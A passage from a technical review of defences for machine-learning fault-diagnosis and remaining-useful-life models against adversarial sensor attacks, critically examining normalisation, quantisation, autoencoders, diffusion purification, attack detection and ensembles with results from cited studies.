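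Suppose two thermometers measure the same bearing and normally agree, and the cleaning step replaces both readings with their average. Averaging completely removes an attack that raises one reading by 0.05 and lowers the other by 0.05. But if the attacker raises both by 0.05, the average also rises by 0.05, and the readings look the same as they would if the bearing were warmer. Every cleaning method has this limit, because it has to keep any change that looks exactly like a real change in the machine.

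How much of an attack survives cleaning depends on how redundant the data are. If real windows of 1,664 numbers all lie near a flat surface with 50 dimensions, projecting a random perturbation onto that surface leaves 3% of its energy, or about 17% of its size. More of a deliberate perturbation survives if the model's gradient lies partly along the surface, and an attacker who knows about the projection can choose a perturbation that lies entirely along it.

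Even then, the damage may be small. If a sensor drifts by three standard deviations over an engine's last 125 cycles, shifting its reading by 0.05 standard deviations along that drift makes the engine look about two cycles older or younger. Larger RUL errors would need changes that do not resemble wear, which a perfect cleaner would remove. The remaining error would be at most about two cycles at ε = 0.05 and 12 or 13 at ε = 0.3. This is only an argument so far, because the main experiments with cleaning concern classification.

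*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (2024) makes a practical case for cleaning inputs in network intrusion detection, a related problem. Adversarial training makes training considerably longer and protects only against the kinds of attack it included. A purifier sits in front of the model, which needs no retraining, and in many cases it does not have to be tailored to a particular attack. That would suit an operator who bought a diagnosis system from a vendor and cannot retrain it.

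### Normalisation

The simplest proposal is to rescale the readings. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Chen and Yan tested this on the Case Western bearing recordings, with nine fault classes and one healthy class, and 1,000 windows of 2,048 samples in each. They trained six networks, all of which diagnosed more than 99% of clean test windows correctly, and attacked them with FGSM and PGD. An untargeted attack succeeded if it caused any wrong diagnosis, while a targeted attack had to produce a particular one. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

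| Network | FGSM, untargeted | PGD, untargeted | FGSM, targeted | PGD, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDCNN (CNN with wide first filters) | 97.50 | 99.90 | 15.85 | 29.55 |
| LeNet | 79.95 | 99.95 | 0.05 | 9.95 |
| Deep residual network | 92.25 | 95.20 | 20.30 | 31.25 |
| AlexNet | 65.80 | 96.40 | 12.75 | 96.50 |
| One-dimensional CNN | 85.55 | 94.25 | 19.45 | 0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 81.45 | 92.15 | 1.35 | 5.45 |

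Targeted PGD beat AlexNet 96.5% of the time and no other network more than 31.25% of the time. The other five all normalised their data, so Chen and Yan concluded that normalisation was protecting them. They placed a normalising layer before AlexNet's first convolution:

y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, and the network learns γ and β during training. They report that AlexNet then resisted both attacks better, and that removing normalisation from the other networks made attacks on them more successful. They show the improvement in a chart and give no figures for it, so only the "before" side of the comparison is exact: untargeted PGD left the original AlexNet with an accuracy of about 4%.

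The case for normalisation started from a single column of the table, and the other columns support it much less. Under untargeted PGD, the five normalised networks did about as badly as AlexNet, and under untargeted FGSM, AlexNet did best.

Chen and Yan argue that normalisation helps by amplifying small differences between classes. But it multiplies the attacker's changes by the same factor, γ/σ, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the signal. Networks also usually fix μ and σ once training ends. The layer then filters nothing out, because it only performs one multiplication and one addition, which the next layer could absorb into its weights. Any benefit has to come from training, where rescaled inputs may plausibly lead the optimiser to less sensitive weights. An operator therefore cannot protect a finished model by adding the layer.

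Rescaling removes some attacks if it computes the mean and standard deviation from each window separately. Adding a constant to a whole channel, or doubling every value in it, then doesn't change the model's input. However, this also removes information about the signal's strength, and a doubling in vibration is often a sign of wear.

The attacks in this study were also large. Chen and Yan measure attack size as the base-10 logarithm of the signal's energy divided by the perturbation's, so a lower figure means a larger attack. Their figure of 1.72 for FGSM on the WDCNN corresponds to a perturbation about 14% as large as the signal, and their 0.73 for PGD corresponds to 43%. They assumed full access to the networks, and the layer has an ordinary gradient, so the attacks on the five normalised networks were presumably computed through it. They report no separate attack designed to defeat the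 defended AlexNet.

### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds each reading to the nearest value on a fixed grid to try to remove small shifts. If standardised readings span −4 to 4 and the grid has 32 levels, the levels are about 0.25 apart. A shift of 0.1 changes a reading's level only if the next rounding threshold in the direction of the shift is within 0.1, which is true of about 0.1/0.25 = 40% of evenly spread readings. The other 60% are the same after rounding as they would have been without the attack. With 256 levels, the spacing is about 0.031, so the same shift moves a reading by three or sometimes four levels, and quantisation hardly reduces it.

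However, the 40% of readings that change level move by the full 0.25, so the average change is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, the same as the original shift. In the linear model with 1,664 weights of size 0.01, a shift of 0.1 moves the output by 1.66. After rounding to 32 levels, about 666 readings change and each moves the output by 0.0025, which also adds up to 1.66. Rounding alone therefore gives no protection, on average, to a model that sums many small changes.

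Rounding can still help when the readings are not evenly spread. If a steady sensor's usual value lies in the middle of a rounding interval, a small shift won't change the rounded value. A model trained on rounded data also has to tolerate rounding errors of up to 0.125 per reading. That is more than the attacker's shift of 0.1, but rounding errors are not coordinated to mislead the model, as the attacker's changes are.

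Pozdnyakov and colleagues retrained their Tennessee Eastman models on quantised data and consider this retraining a necessary part of the method. They tried grids from 4 to 256 levels and chose 32 because a coarse grid erases differences between faults and a fine one fails to remove the attack. The multilayer network kept 80% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.03, but from ε = 0.12 upwards it did worse than the same network without a defence.

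Rounding also hinders gradient attacks. Its output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the input. This is called gradient masking, and an attacker can get around it by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. None of the six attacks that Pozdnyakov and colleagues describe specifically accounts for the rounding.

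### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. An encoder compresses the window into a smaller set of numbers, the code, and a decoder rebuilds the window from them. The code has no room for every detail, so the network has to exploit the relationships between sensors, as it could by storing one number for the two thermometers. Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained theirs on the loss

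L = Σ |AE(x + η)ᵢ − xᵢ|,

where η is random noise and AE(x + η) is the reconstruction. The autoencoder receives the noisy window, but the loss compares its output with the clean one, so it learns to remove noise as well as to compress. In use, every window passes through the autoencoder and the classifier reads only the reconstruction.

Reconstruction removes real detail along with the noise, including brief transients and faint signs of an early fault, which are hard to compress. A classifier trained on raw windows may depend on those details, and the autoencoder alters them in every window, attacked or not. A classifier trained on reconstructed windows learns to use the features that survive. Pozdnyakov and colleagues tried both versions, and the retrained classifier was more robust and slightly more accurate on clean data, at 0.77 against 0.75. However, retraining cannot recover what the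 autoencoder has deleted, and both figures are well below the undefended model's 0.90. Their autoencoder was a simple one with linear layers, and they expect better designs to lose less.

The random noise in the loss is a poor substitute for an attack, for the same reason that tolerance of sensor noise is weak evidence of robustness. The autoencoder is also a neural network with its own gradient, so an attacker can search for a small input change that the autoencoder amplifies, or one that makes it reconstruct a different fault. Pozdnyakov and colleagues write that the vulnerability of autoencoders themselves still needs study.

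### Autoencoder against adversarial training on a wind turbine

Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025) directly compared cleaning the input with adversarial training in *Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines*. They used 11 months of records, taken every ten minutes in 2014 and 2015, from a 3-megawatt turbine off southern Ireland. They predicted faults 30 minutes ahead with a random forest, an LSTM and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

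None of Tusher and colleagues' attacks uses the model's gradient. A scaling attack multiplies readings by 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8 over short stretches of five records, a pulse attack does so at isolated points, and a mixed attack combines the two. The attacks cover 40% of the test data. Tusher and colleagues name the wind-speed sensor as the target, so at the highest intensity a wind of 10 metres per second would read as 18. These are crude falsifications rather than small optimised changes, but an intruder could make them without any knowledge of the model.

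The accuracies at the highest intensity, in per cent, were:

| Model | Defence | No attack | Scaling | Pulse | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | None | 94.31 | 80.29 | 80.24 | 80.37 |
| LSTM | Autoencoder | 90.07 | 88.81 | 88.75 | 88.85 |
| LSTM | Adversarial training | 94.32 | 93.68 | 93.73 | 93.67 |
| XGBoost | None | 98.96 | 96.27 | 96.16 | 96.13 |
| XGBoost | Adversarial training | 98.97 | 99.01 | 96.12 | 96.09 |
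| Random forest | None | 99.28 | 93.06 | 92.60 | 92.68 |
| Random forest | Adversarial training | 99.28 | 99.23 | 92.86 | 93.16 |

The autoencoder was trained only on clean data, yet it limited the LSTM's loss under attack to 1.3 points, compared with 14 without a defence. This supports the claim that cleaning does not depend on the attack. But the autoencoder also lowered the LSTM's score by more than four points when there was no attack. Adversarial training did better in every column and did not lower the score when there was no attack.

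Adversarial training had an easier test, though. Its training data included scaling and pulse attacks at an intensity of 0.6 (readings multiplied by 1.6), and the test used the same two kinds at 0.4 to 0.8. Cleaning ought to have the advantage against an unanticipated attack. Tusher and colleagues tested one such attack, which adds a random positive amount to the readings, but they report results only for the adversarially trained models. The LSTM stayed above 90%, but there is no autoencoder result to compare it with.

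The study paired the autoencoder only with the LSTM, so it offers no comparison for the tree models. Adversarially trained XGBoost scored above 98.9% under severe scaling attacks but about 96.1% under pulse and mixed attacks, the same as XGBoost with no defence. Tusher and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained model stays above 98.9% under severe attack, which their results support for scaling but not for pulse or mixed attacks.

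The autoencoder may also have been a poor example of its kind. Its code holds 1,024 numbers and the study selected 14 measurements at each time step, so the code is larger than the input unless the windows are longer than 73 time steps. An autoencoder whose code is larger than its input can copy an attacked window instead of cleaning it, unless other limits on its training prevent this.

The four-point loss of accuracy is worse than it looks, because only 1.1% of the original records precede a fault and Tusher and colleagues balanced the two classes with synthetic fault records. If the errors fall evenly on both classes, the autoencoder raises the false-alarm rate from 5.7% to 9.9% of healthy records. At one prediction every ten minutes, the turbine's false alarms rise from about 8 a day to 14. The number of missed faults under attack is unclear, because the reported recall matches the accuracy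 almost exactly in most attacked cases. This suggests that the recall is an average over both classes rather than the share of real faults found.

### Detecting first, then purifying

So far, cleaning the input has not reliably avoided the need to retrain the model, which was part of its appeal. Normalisation and quantisation need a model trained with them, Pozdnyakov's classifier did better after retraining, and Tusher and colleagues trained the autoencoder and the LSTM together. The methods that do leave the model unchanged are purifiers, which are designed to return a window so close to the original that the existing model gives the same output.

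*DFDAN* (2024) proposes a defense for fault diagnosis from vibration signals, an auxiliary network that plugs into an existing model. One branch of the network extracts features that stay the same when someone attacks the signal, and the other extracts the features that the attack disturbs. The network learns to separate them from attacked examples, which a dedicated procedure generates near the boundary between diagnoses. *DFDAN* claims that the defense is independent of specific attacks, which therefore means that what the network learns from these examples should carry over to other attacks.

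The network first checks each window for tampering and purifies only those it flags, which limits the loss of accuracy on clean windows. Suppose a diagnosis model is right on 99% of clean windows, but on only 90% if they are purified first. Purifying every window would lower clean accuracy by nine points, but if the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean windows, the loss is less than half a point. However, any attack the detector misses reaches the model unpurified. If the detector catches 90% of attacks, and the model is right on 85% of those after purification and on 20% of the missed ones, its accuracy under attack is 78.5%.

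Purification then takes place in the frequency domain, because rebuilding a vibration signal sample by sample is ill-posed, as many different clean signals could have led to the same attacked one. Frequency content helps narrow the possibilities. A damaged bearing produces impacts at regular intervals, which concentrate energy in certain bands, while an FGSM perturbation with irregular signs spreads its energy across the whole spectrum. Keeping only a tenth of the frequencies would remove about 90% of such a perturbation's energy. It would do less against an attack shaped in the frequency domain, such as the one in *Black box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, which imitates characteristic frequency components.

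The abstract of *DFDAN* reports that the method improves robustness on public datasets while maintaining standard accuracy. It gives no figures and mentions no attack on the auxiliary network. Testing such an attack would be especially informative because the method uses both a detector and a purifier, and an attacker who evades the detector also avoids the purifier.

### Diffusion models

Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced the approach for image classifiers in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). The purifier first adds random noise to the input:

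xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · η,

where η is standard Gaussian noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the step t increases. A network trained on clean data then estimates the noise and removes it, usually over many small steps. It has learned what clean data look like, so it fills in what the noise destroyed with something typical of clean data.

Adding enough noise to an attacked input hides the attack. At a given step, the noise turns the clean window and its attacked copy into two distributions of possible noisy windows. Their centres are ‖δ‖/s standard deviations apart, where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation and s = √((1 − a)/a) is the noise relative to the remaining signal. An attack that shifts all 1,664 readings by 0.05 has length 0.05 × √1664 ≈ 2.04. When s = 1, the distributions are about two standard deviations apart and traces of the attack remain easy to see. When s =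 4, they are about half a standard deviation apart and overlap heavily, so the denoiser will produce much the same output for either window.

The same noise hides real differences. If two faults differ by half a standard deviation in a typical reading, their windows are about 20 apart, which is still five noise standard deviations at s = 4, so purification works well. But an incipient fault that moves a typical reading by only 0.05 standard deviations changes the window as little as the attack does, and the denoiser will tend to erase it too. This is a drawback for predictive maintenance, which aims to catch faults while they are still small.

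The amount of noise is therefore the critical setting. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) likewise states that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content. *NADD* (2026) describes the resulting misclassifications of purified data as a limitation of existing purifiers under stronger attacks, and proposes a framework that can use more noise with less damage.

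Audio researchers, who also work with long one-dimensional signals like vibration, have tried other solutions. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes several. SSNI sets the noise level separately for each sample. DAP skips the added noise and runs the full denoising process directly on the attacked recording, which gives better audio quality but takes longer. DAP also requires a large collection of attacked recordings for training, so it loses much of the independence from the attack that made purification attractive.

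Nie and colleagues attacked their own cleaning step, using gradients computed through the whole diffusion process, and still reported better robustness than earlier defences. They say the method is too slow for real-time tasks, which they consider a major limitation. Speed matters less for maintenance. The wind-turbine records arrive every ten minutes and most Tennessee Eastman variables every three minutes, so a purifier that takes several seconds would be fast enough for either.

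### Purification guided by a physical model

Diffusion purification has been tested on factory data, though for quality control rather than predictive maintenance. *A Physics-Aware Latent Diffusion Framework for Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), from the University of Patras, uses it to protect quality control on a line that heats steel bars and descales them with pressurised water before forming. An LSTM already in service there classifies each bar as good or defective from nine signals recorded for six seconds at 100 readings a second. The dataset covers more than 40,000 bars from four weeks of production, making this one of the few tests in the field to use data from a working plant.

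Their purifier addresses a specific weakness of diffusion, which is that the denoiser may produce a signal that looks typical but is physically impossible. They added a digital twin, a small mathematical model that tracks the state of the line as it runs. Each window goes through these steps:

1. An encoder converts the window into a code.
2. The diffusion network estimates the noise in the code and removes it, in a single step to save time.
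3. A decoder turns the code back into sensor signals, and the twin checks them against its constraints.
4. The purifier adjusts the code to reduce any violations, and the decoder produces the final window for the LSTM.

The constraints set a minimum, a maximum and a rate limit for each signal. The surface temperature after heating, for example, must stay between 1,050 and 1,300 °C and change by no more than 1 °C per reading. Two further constraints keep the total energy within 100 kilojoules of the twin's estimate and the main signals close to its predictions. Each constraint gives a residual r, which is zero when the signal satisfies it and otherwise grows with the violation. The purifier combines the residuals into a penalty P, a weighted sum of their squares, and moves the code z a small step downhill:

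z ← z − λ ∇P, with λ = 0.05.

The attacks were FGSM and PGD at 1% to 3% of each signal's physical range, together with ordinary disturbances such as spikes and missing samples. The researchers compared their method with a simple low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes, and with diffusion alone:

| Cleaning step | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | 95th-percentile delay (ms) |
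|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 61.0 | 32 |
| Low-pass filter and clipping | 92.9 | 68.4 | 36 |
| Diffusion alone | 92.1 | 73.2 | 148 |
| Diffusion with the twin | 92.8 | 81.5 | 193 |

This result is the clearest support for cleaning without retraining, because the LSTM was unchanged. The method lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points, and the delay is trivial on a line that produces a bar every 45 seconds. Under attack, diffusion with the physical constraints gained 8.3 points over diffusion alone. The constraints also recovered half of the clean accuracy that diffusion had lost. The filter delivered more than a third of the total gain in four milliseconds, so studies of elaborate purifiers should always include one.

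The accuracy figures are easy to misread because about 91% of the bars are good, so a model that passed every bar would score 91% under any attack. The unprotected model's reported false-reject rate under attack is 9.6%, so its accuracy could not fall below about 81% even if it missed every defect. The reported 61.0% must therefore come from a different mixture of bars, which the study does not explain. Its confusion matrices still show that the purifier improved defect detection and reduced false rejects.

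The Patras researchers also attacked the cleaning step, in what they call a lightweight evaluation, and accuracy at the 3% budget fell by about another 4.5%. Neither this attack nor the main ones had to respect the rate limits. A 3% budget lets the attacker shift the temperature by 7.5 °C in either direction, so consecutive readings can differ by 15 °C, while the twin's limit is 1 °C. Such abrupt changes are the easiest perturbations for a physical model to remove.

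A smoother attack would be harder to catch. If the temperature was otherwise steady, an attacker could raise it by 1 °C per reading and reach the full 7.5 °C in less than a tenth of a second. A constant 3% shift in the furnace's power (9 kilowatts) would add 54 kilojoules over the window, well within the tolerance of 100 kilojoules. But the attacker could no longer choose a separate direction for every reading, a freedom that gives FGSM and PGD much of their strength. The best test of the case for cleaning would be an experiment measuring how much damage a physically plausible attack could still do.

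## The case for detecting attacks and combining defences

Adversarial training and input cleaning usually treat every window alike, so they can reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. For example, the autoencoder that Tusher and colleagues tested on a wind turbine lowered their LSTM's accuracy on untouched data by four points. Supporters of detection consider this wasteful, since most windows are genuine. They would run an accurate standard model by default and switch to a robust one only when a window looks tampered with. Others would run several models at once and combine their answers, hoping that an attack that misleads one will not mislead the rest. Both groups believe that no single model can be both robust and as accurate as possible on clean data.

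Detection also gives the operator a reason to look for an intruder, who could go unnoticed if the model simply gave the right answer despite the attack. An attacker who wants to delay a repair usually has to falsify readings for a long period, which gives the operator time to collect evidence. Suppose a weak detector flags only 30% of attacked windows and 1% of clean ones. If the operator checks ten well-separated windows and investigates when at least two are flagged, they will catch 85% of sustained attacks and raise a false alarm in 0.4% of checks when there is no attack, provided that the detector's errors in different windows are independent.

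### When switching beats either model alone

Suppose a standard model is right on 95% of clean windows and 25% of attacked ones, while an adversarially trained model is right on 90% and 75%. A detector sends each window to one of the two. It misses a share m of the attacks and wrongly flags a share f of the clean windows. Write a for accuracy on clean windows and b for accuracy on attacked ones, with the subscript s for the standard model and r for the robust one. Switching then gives

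clean accuracy = a_s − f(a_s − a_r),

accuracy under attack = b_r − m(b_r − b_s).

With m = 20% and f = 5%, the combined system is right on 94.75% of clean windows and 65% of attacked ones. It has nearly all of the standard model's clean accuracy and most of the robust model's accuracy under attack.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on π, the share of windows under attack. Switching beats the standard model alone when

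π(1 − m)(b_r − b_s) > (1 − π) f (a_s − a_r),

and it beats the robust model alone when

(1 − π)(1 − f)(a_s − a_r) > π m (b_r − b_s).

In this example, switching is the best choice when attackers alter between about 0.6% and 32% of windows. At 10%, it is right 91.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the standard model and 88.5% for the robust one. Such a range exists whenever m + f is below 1, meaning the detector flags attacked windows more often than clean ones. False alarms do little harm here because they only send a window to a slightly less accurate model.

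The formulas assume that the detector's mistakes fall on typical windows, which is doubtful. The attacks it misses are probably milder than average, which helps. But its false alarms will tend to fall on unusual windows, including those from an engine that is starting to fail in an unfamiliar way. The less accurate model would then handle some of the cases that matter most.

For RUL, the same calculation uses squared errors, so missed attacks have a larger effect on the result. If the standard model's RMSE under attack is 40 cycles and the robust model's is 15, a detector that misses 10% of attacks gives a combined RMSE of √(0.9 × 15² + 0.1 × 40²) ≈ 19 cycles. The missed attacks account for 44% of the squared error.

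### A detector that chooses between two models

*DODEM* applies this arrangement to RUL prediction on all four C-MAPSS subsets. Its detector reduces each window of 80 cycles to 37 features. Eight are simple statistics, such as the minimum, mean and standard deviation. Four come from chaos theory and measure how irregular a signal is (sample entropy, the Hurst exponent, the Lyapunov exponent and detrended fluctuation analysis). The rationale for these four is that even a small perturbation makes a signal more complex. An autoencoder supplies the other 25.

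The detector learns only from clean data and flags whatever looks new. The researchers tried two methods. Local outlier factor compares the density of training windows around a new window with the density around its 20 nearest neighbours, and flags windows in relatively sparse regions. A one-class support vector machine draws a tight boundary around the training windows and flags everything outside it.

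They scored both methods with F2, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are real) with recall R (the share of attacks caught) and gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

Local outlier factor averaged 89% and the one-class support vector machine 63%. Local outlier factor reached 100% on FD001, the simplest subset, and 80% on FD004, the hardest. These figures are optimistic because the researchers tried six settings for each method and reported the best score on the test data. An operator with no labelled attacks could not choose the setting that way.

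On FD003, the F2 score for local outlier factor rose from 78% when 1% of the windows were adversarial to 98% when 20% were. F2 rises with the share of attacks even if the detector behaves identically, so the increase does not by itself show that rare attacks are harder to recognise, which is *DODEM*'s explanation. For example, a detector that catches every attack and flags 1.4% of clean windows scores 78% when 1% of windows are adversarial and 99% when 20% are. At the 1% share, more than half of its alarms would be false, yet a detector that catches 74% of attacks and never raises a false alarm would also score 78%. *DODEM* reports neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate, so its results cannot be used directly in the formulas above.

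The robust half of the system is an adversarially retrained copy of each RUL network. To make the training attacks realistic, the researchers assumed that an attacker would not have the plant's own data, so they computed FGSM examples on a substitute CNN trained on a different C-MAPSS subset. Surprisingly, this made the attacks more damaging. Examples from a CNN trained on FD001 raised the average RMSE on FD002 to 79.9 cycles, compared with 46.7 for examples from a CNN trained on FD002 itself.

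Each network then trained for 30 more epochs with FGSM examples equal to 1% of the training data. This lowered error under attack by 40% on average and by up to 67%. Adding examples from a second substitute did not lower the error further on average. The retrained networks did clearly worse than the standard ones on clean data, which is the reason for the switch.

In the final test, the researchers attacked between 1% and 20% of the windows at ε = 0.1. They used FGSM, BIM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a version of BIM in which each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps. The table shows the average percentage by which switching reduced RMSE, compared with using the standard or the retrained networks alone.

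| Subset | FGSM, vs standard | FGSM, vs retrained | BIM, vs standard | BIM, vs retrained | MIM, vs standard | MIM, vs retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 26.8 | 17.7 | 33.0 | 21.4 | 21.2 | 15.4 |
| FD002 | 40.5 | 35.5 | 45.0 | 36.5 | 48.6 | 34.6 |
| FD003 | 42.7 | 29.5 | 45.4 | 33.7 | 49.0 | 31.4 |
| FD004 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 31.3 |

The largest single gains were 64.6% over standard training (MIM on FD003) and 52% over retraining (FGSM on FD004).

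Some of these gains are hard to explain. On FD003 under FGSM, the average gain over the standard networks is 42.7% and the largest is 45.1%. If the average covers the same four attack shares as the detector tests (1%, 5%, 10% and 20%), the gain must be at least 35% even when only 1% of windows are adversarial. On the other 99%, which are clean, the system can hardly do better than the standard network it uses. For the overall RMSE to fall by 35%, the standard network's error under attack would therefore have to be about 12 times its clean error. *STEWART* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2022) reports ratios of only 5.0 to 8.7 for the same seven types of network on FD003, at the same budget and averaged over four attacks.

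*DODEM* calls its test attacks white-box, but the researchers computed them on the original, standard networks. The tests on the retrained networks therefore used only transfer attacks, and *DODEM* describes no attack designed to evade the detector.

### Models that fail differently

Combining models can reduce the effect of an attack. In the earlier example, an attack at ε = 0.05 shifted the output of a linear model with 1,664 weights of size 0.01 by 0.83. An operator could instead average four such models whose weights have independent signs. The models can still agree on real data, because real readings vary in far fewer than 1,664 independent ways. An attack on one model moves the average by about 0.21, since it barely changes the outputs of the other three. An attacker who knows all four models can still move each reading only up or down, so the effects partly cancel wherever the weights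 differ in sign. The best attack then moves the average by 0.31, or by 0.20 with ten models. But if the four models share the same weaknesses, the shift stays at 0.83.

*Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) makes the same argument for image classifiers. When the members of an ensemble make different errors, a single input is unlikely to raise every member's loss at once, regardless of the attack that produced it.

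Whether combining models protects machinery depends on how different the models are. In tests on Case Western bearing data in Gungor (2023), *Towards Intelligent, Secure, and Efficient Industrial Internet of Things*, attacks computed on a CNN also reduced the accuracy of six other models, but by different amounts. Accuracy fell by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 for three hybrid networks with convolutional layers, 1.5 for an LSTM and 1.4 for a GRU. It fell least, by a factor of 1.24, for a hyperdimensional classifier, which converts each window of data into a vector of 10,000 numbers and compares it with one such vector per fault. This supports the idea that dissimilar models share fewer weaknesses.

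The engine data, however, suggest that averaging a CNN, an LSTM and a GRU would remove little of the damage, because the same altered readings mislead all three. On FD002, attacks computed on the CNN multiplied the LSTM's error by 8.5, while attacks computed on the LSTM itself multiplied it by 7.8. The corresponding factors for the GRU were 7.9 and 7.5.

Habibollahi Najaf Abadi found that an ensemble of bearing classifiers avoided the sharp drops in F1 that some single models suffered under FGSM. However, k-nearest neighbours was almost unaffected on its own in the same experiment, so the ensemble mainly protected against choosing a vulnerable model.

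### Stacking

Gungor and colleagues built the main ensemble defence for RUL, using a method called stacking. They trained ten networks on 70% of the training data and used the remaining 30% to train a meta-learner, a second-level model that combines the networks' predictions into one. For the meta-learner, they tried linear regression and three methods based on decision trees (random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost).

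They measured vulnerability as the RMSE under attack divided by the clean RMSE, averaged over four attacks at ε = 0.1. They started with the two least vulnerable networks, added others one at a time, and stopped after two additions that did not help. They used data from the four C-MAPSS subsets and from laboratory tests on 27 lithium-ion batteries.

| Dataset | Networks in the best ensemble | Error ratio, best single network | Error ratio, best ensemble | Reduction |
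|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 3 | 5.21 | 3.76 | 27.8% |
| FD002 | 2 | 4.34 | 2.88 | 33.6% |
| FD003 | 5 | 5.00 | 4.49 | 10.2% |
| FD004 | 6 | 4.63 | 3.32 | 28.3% |
| Batteries | 4 | 4.49 | 2.34 | 47.9% |

The paper claims an improvement of up to 60%, and 48% on average, but both figures are for the batteries alone. The 60% is the result for one attack, and the 48% is the average over attacks. Across the five datasets, the average is about 30%.

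Even that is probably too high, because the researchers used the test results to choose the number of networks and the meta-learner. Over all the ensembles they tried, the average ratio was 6.43 with linear regression as the meta-learner, 4.91 with random forest, 4.88 with XGBoost and 4.47 with AdaBoost. The best single networks averaged 4.73, so a typical ensemble did about as well as they did, and the ensembles using linear regression did worse.

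The ratio is also a poor measure of a defence. A model that always predicts 60 cycles has a perfect ratio of 1, because no attack can change its prediction. An ensemble can likewise improve its ratio by becoming less accurate on clean data, and the paper doesn't report the clean errors needed to rule this out.

The tree-based methods may have done better because they predict by combining values learned from the training labels, so they can hardly predict a life much longer than any in the training data. Linear regression, however, passes on an absurd estimate of 250 cycles from one of its networks. If this explains the gap, capping each network's output would bring much of the same benefit without an ensemble.

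The attacks look weak. BIM did the least damage of the four, even though its many steps should make it stronger than single-step FGSM, which did more. It took 100 steps of 0.001, so a reading reached the full budget of 0.1 only if every step moved it in the same direction. The researchers also seem to have attacked each network separately and fed the resulting predictions to the meta-learner. This is harsher than a real attack in one way, because in a plant all the networks would read the same altered window. But they describe no attack on the ensemble's final prediction.

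Gungor later combined the two ideas by training a CNN on FGSM examples from several unlike networks. The method measures how alike two networks F and G are by the angle between their loss gradients,

|∇ℓ_F · ∇ℓ_G| / (‖∇ℓ_F‖ ‖∇ℓ_G‖),

and picks the networks least similar to the CNN. The thesis reports that this improves resilience by 43% on average. However, the test computed attacks on the newly trained CNN and measured the damage they did to the original, undefended networks. It shows that the new CNN would be a poor substitute model for an attacker, but doesn't measure how well that CNN resists attacks itself.

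### Repeating a prediction with random omissions

An operator can also get varied predictions from a single model by hiding different readings each time. At the 2020 conference of the Prognostics and Health Management Society, Zhou, Canady and colleagues, in *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning*, proposed a defence that works as follows:

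1. Set a random share of the readings in the window to zero.
2. Let an autoencoder fill the gaps from the readings that remain.
3. Predict from the repaired window.
4. Repeat this ten times and average five of the predictions.

If attacks on the training data mostly raise the model's RUL estimates, the system averages the five lowest estimates. If they mostly lower them, it averages the five highest, and otherwise it averages the middle five. Averaging the lowest is also the cautious choice for maintenance, because overestimating RUL is usually the worse mistake.

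The "structural context" in the title is a rough map of the engine. Readings from sensors on the same component tend to change together, and the researchers expected an attack to push them in the same direction. Their semantic dropout therefore hides strongly related sensors more often than weakly related ones, at rates from half to one and a half times the base rate.

They tested an LSTM on FD001 under a 50-step PGD attack that could change the 21 sensors but not the three control settings. They also tried the defence on a second LSTM that they had trained with added Gaussian noise. The mean absolute errors at a base rate of 40%, in cycles, were:

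| Budget ε | Standard, no defence | Standard, plain dropout | Standard, semantic dropout | Noise-trained, no defence | Noise-trained, semantic dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4 | 18.4 | 19.1 | 16.6 | 20.7 |
| 0.02 | 47.1 | 35.8 | 23.5 | 65.4 | 26.8 |
| 0.06 | 68.4 | 56.6 | 45.8 | 89.8 | 37.3 |
| 0.10 | 73.1 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 100.6 | 39.6 |

Semantic dropout halved the error at the smallest of these attack budgets, where the engine map clearly improved on plain dropout. On clean data, semantic dropout raised the error by 43%. At ε = 0.10, even the best combination in the table was off by 40 cycles on average, which is too inaccurate for scheduling repairs. Training with noise alone made the model more vulnerable, another sign that tolerance of noise is a poor guide to robustness.

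On a simpler task, deciding whether an engine had 15 cycles or fewer left, the attack at ε = 0.10 cut the undefended model's accuracy from 94.6% to 2.2%. With noise training and semantic dropout, accuracy was 67.7% under attack and 86% on clean data. With three health classes, accuracy under attack was 62.4% with the same defence and 58.1% without it. The percentages imply a test set of 93 engines, so that difference is only four engines.

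Zhou and colleagues state that the attacker knows both the predictor and the autoencoder. But an attacker who knows about the random omissions would compute the gradient for many different omissions and follow the average. Zhou and colleagues describe no such step. They also cite a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner in support of randomisation, although according to its title, obfuscated gradients "give a false sense of security".

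### Rounding the data before adversarial training

Defences can also work together inside one model. Pozdnyakov and colleagues combined quantisation with adversarial training on the Tennessee Eastman data. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean data because the network has to fit distorted windows as well as genuine ones. Rounding the data first should remove some of the distortion from each training attack, leaving the network less of it to fit.

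On the 32-level grid, an attack at ε = 0.03 leaves about 88% of evenly spread readings unchanged from the clean copy, so the network can still use most of what it learned from genuine data.

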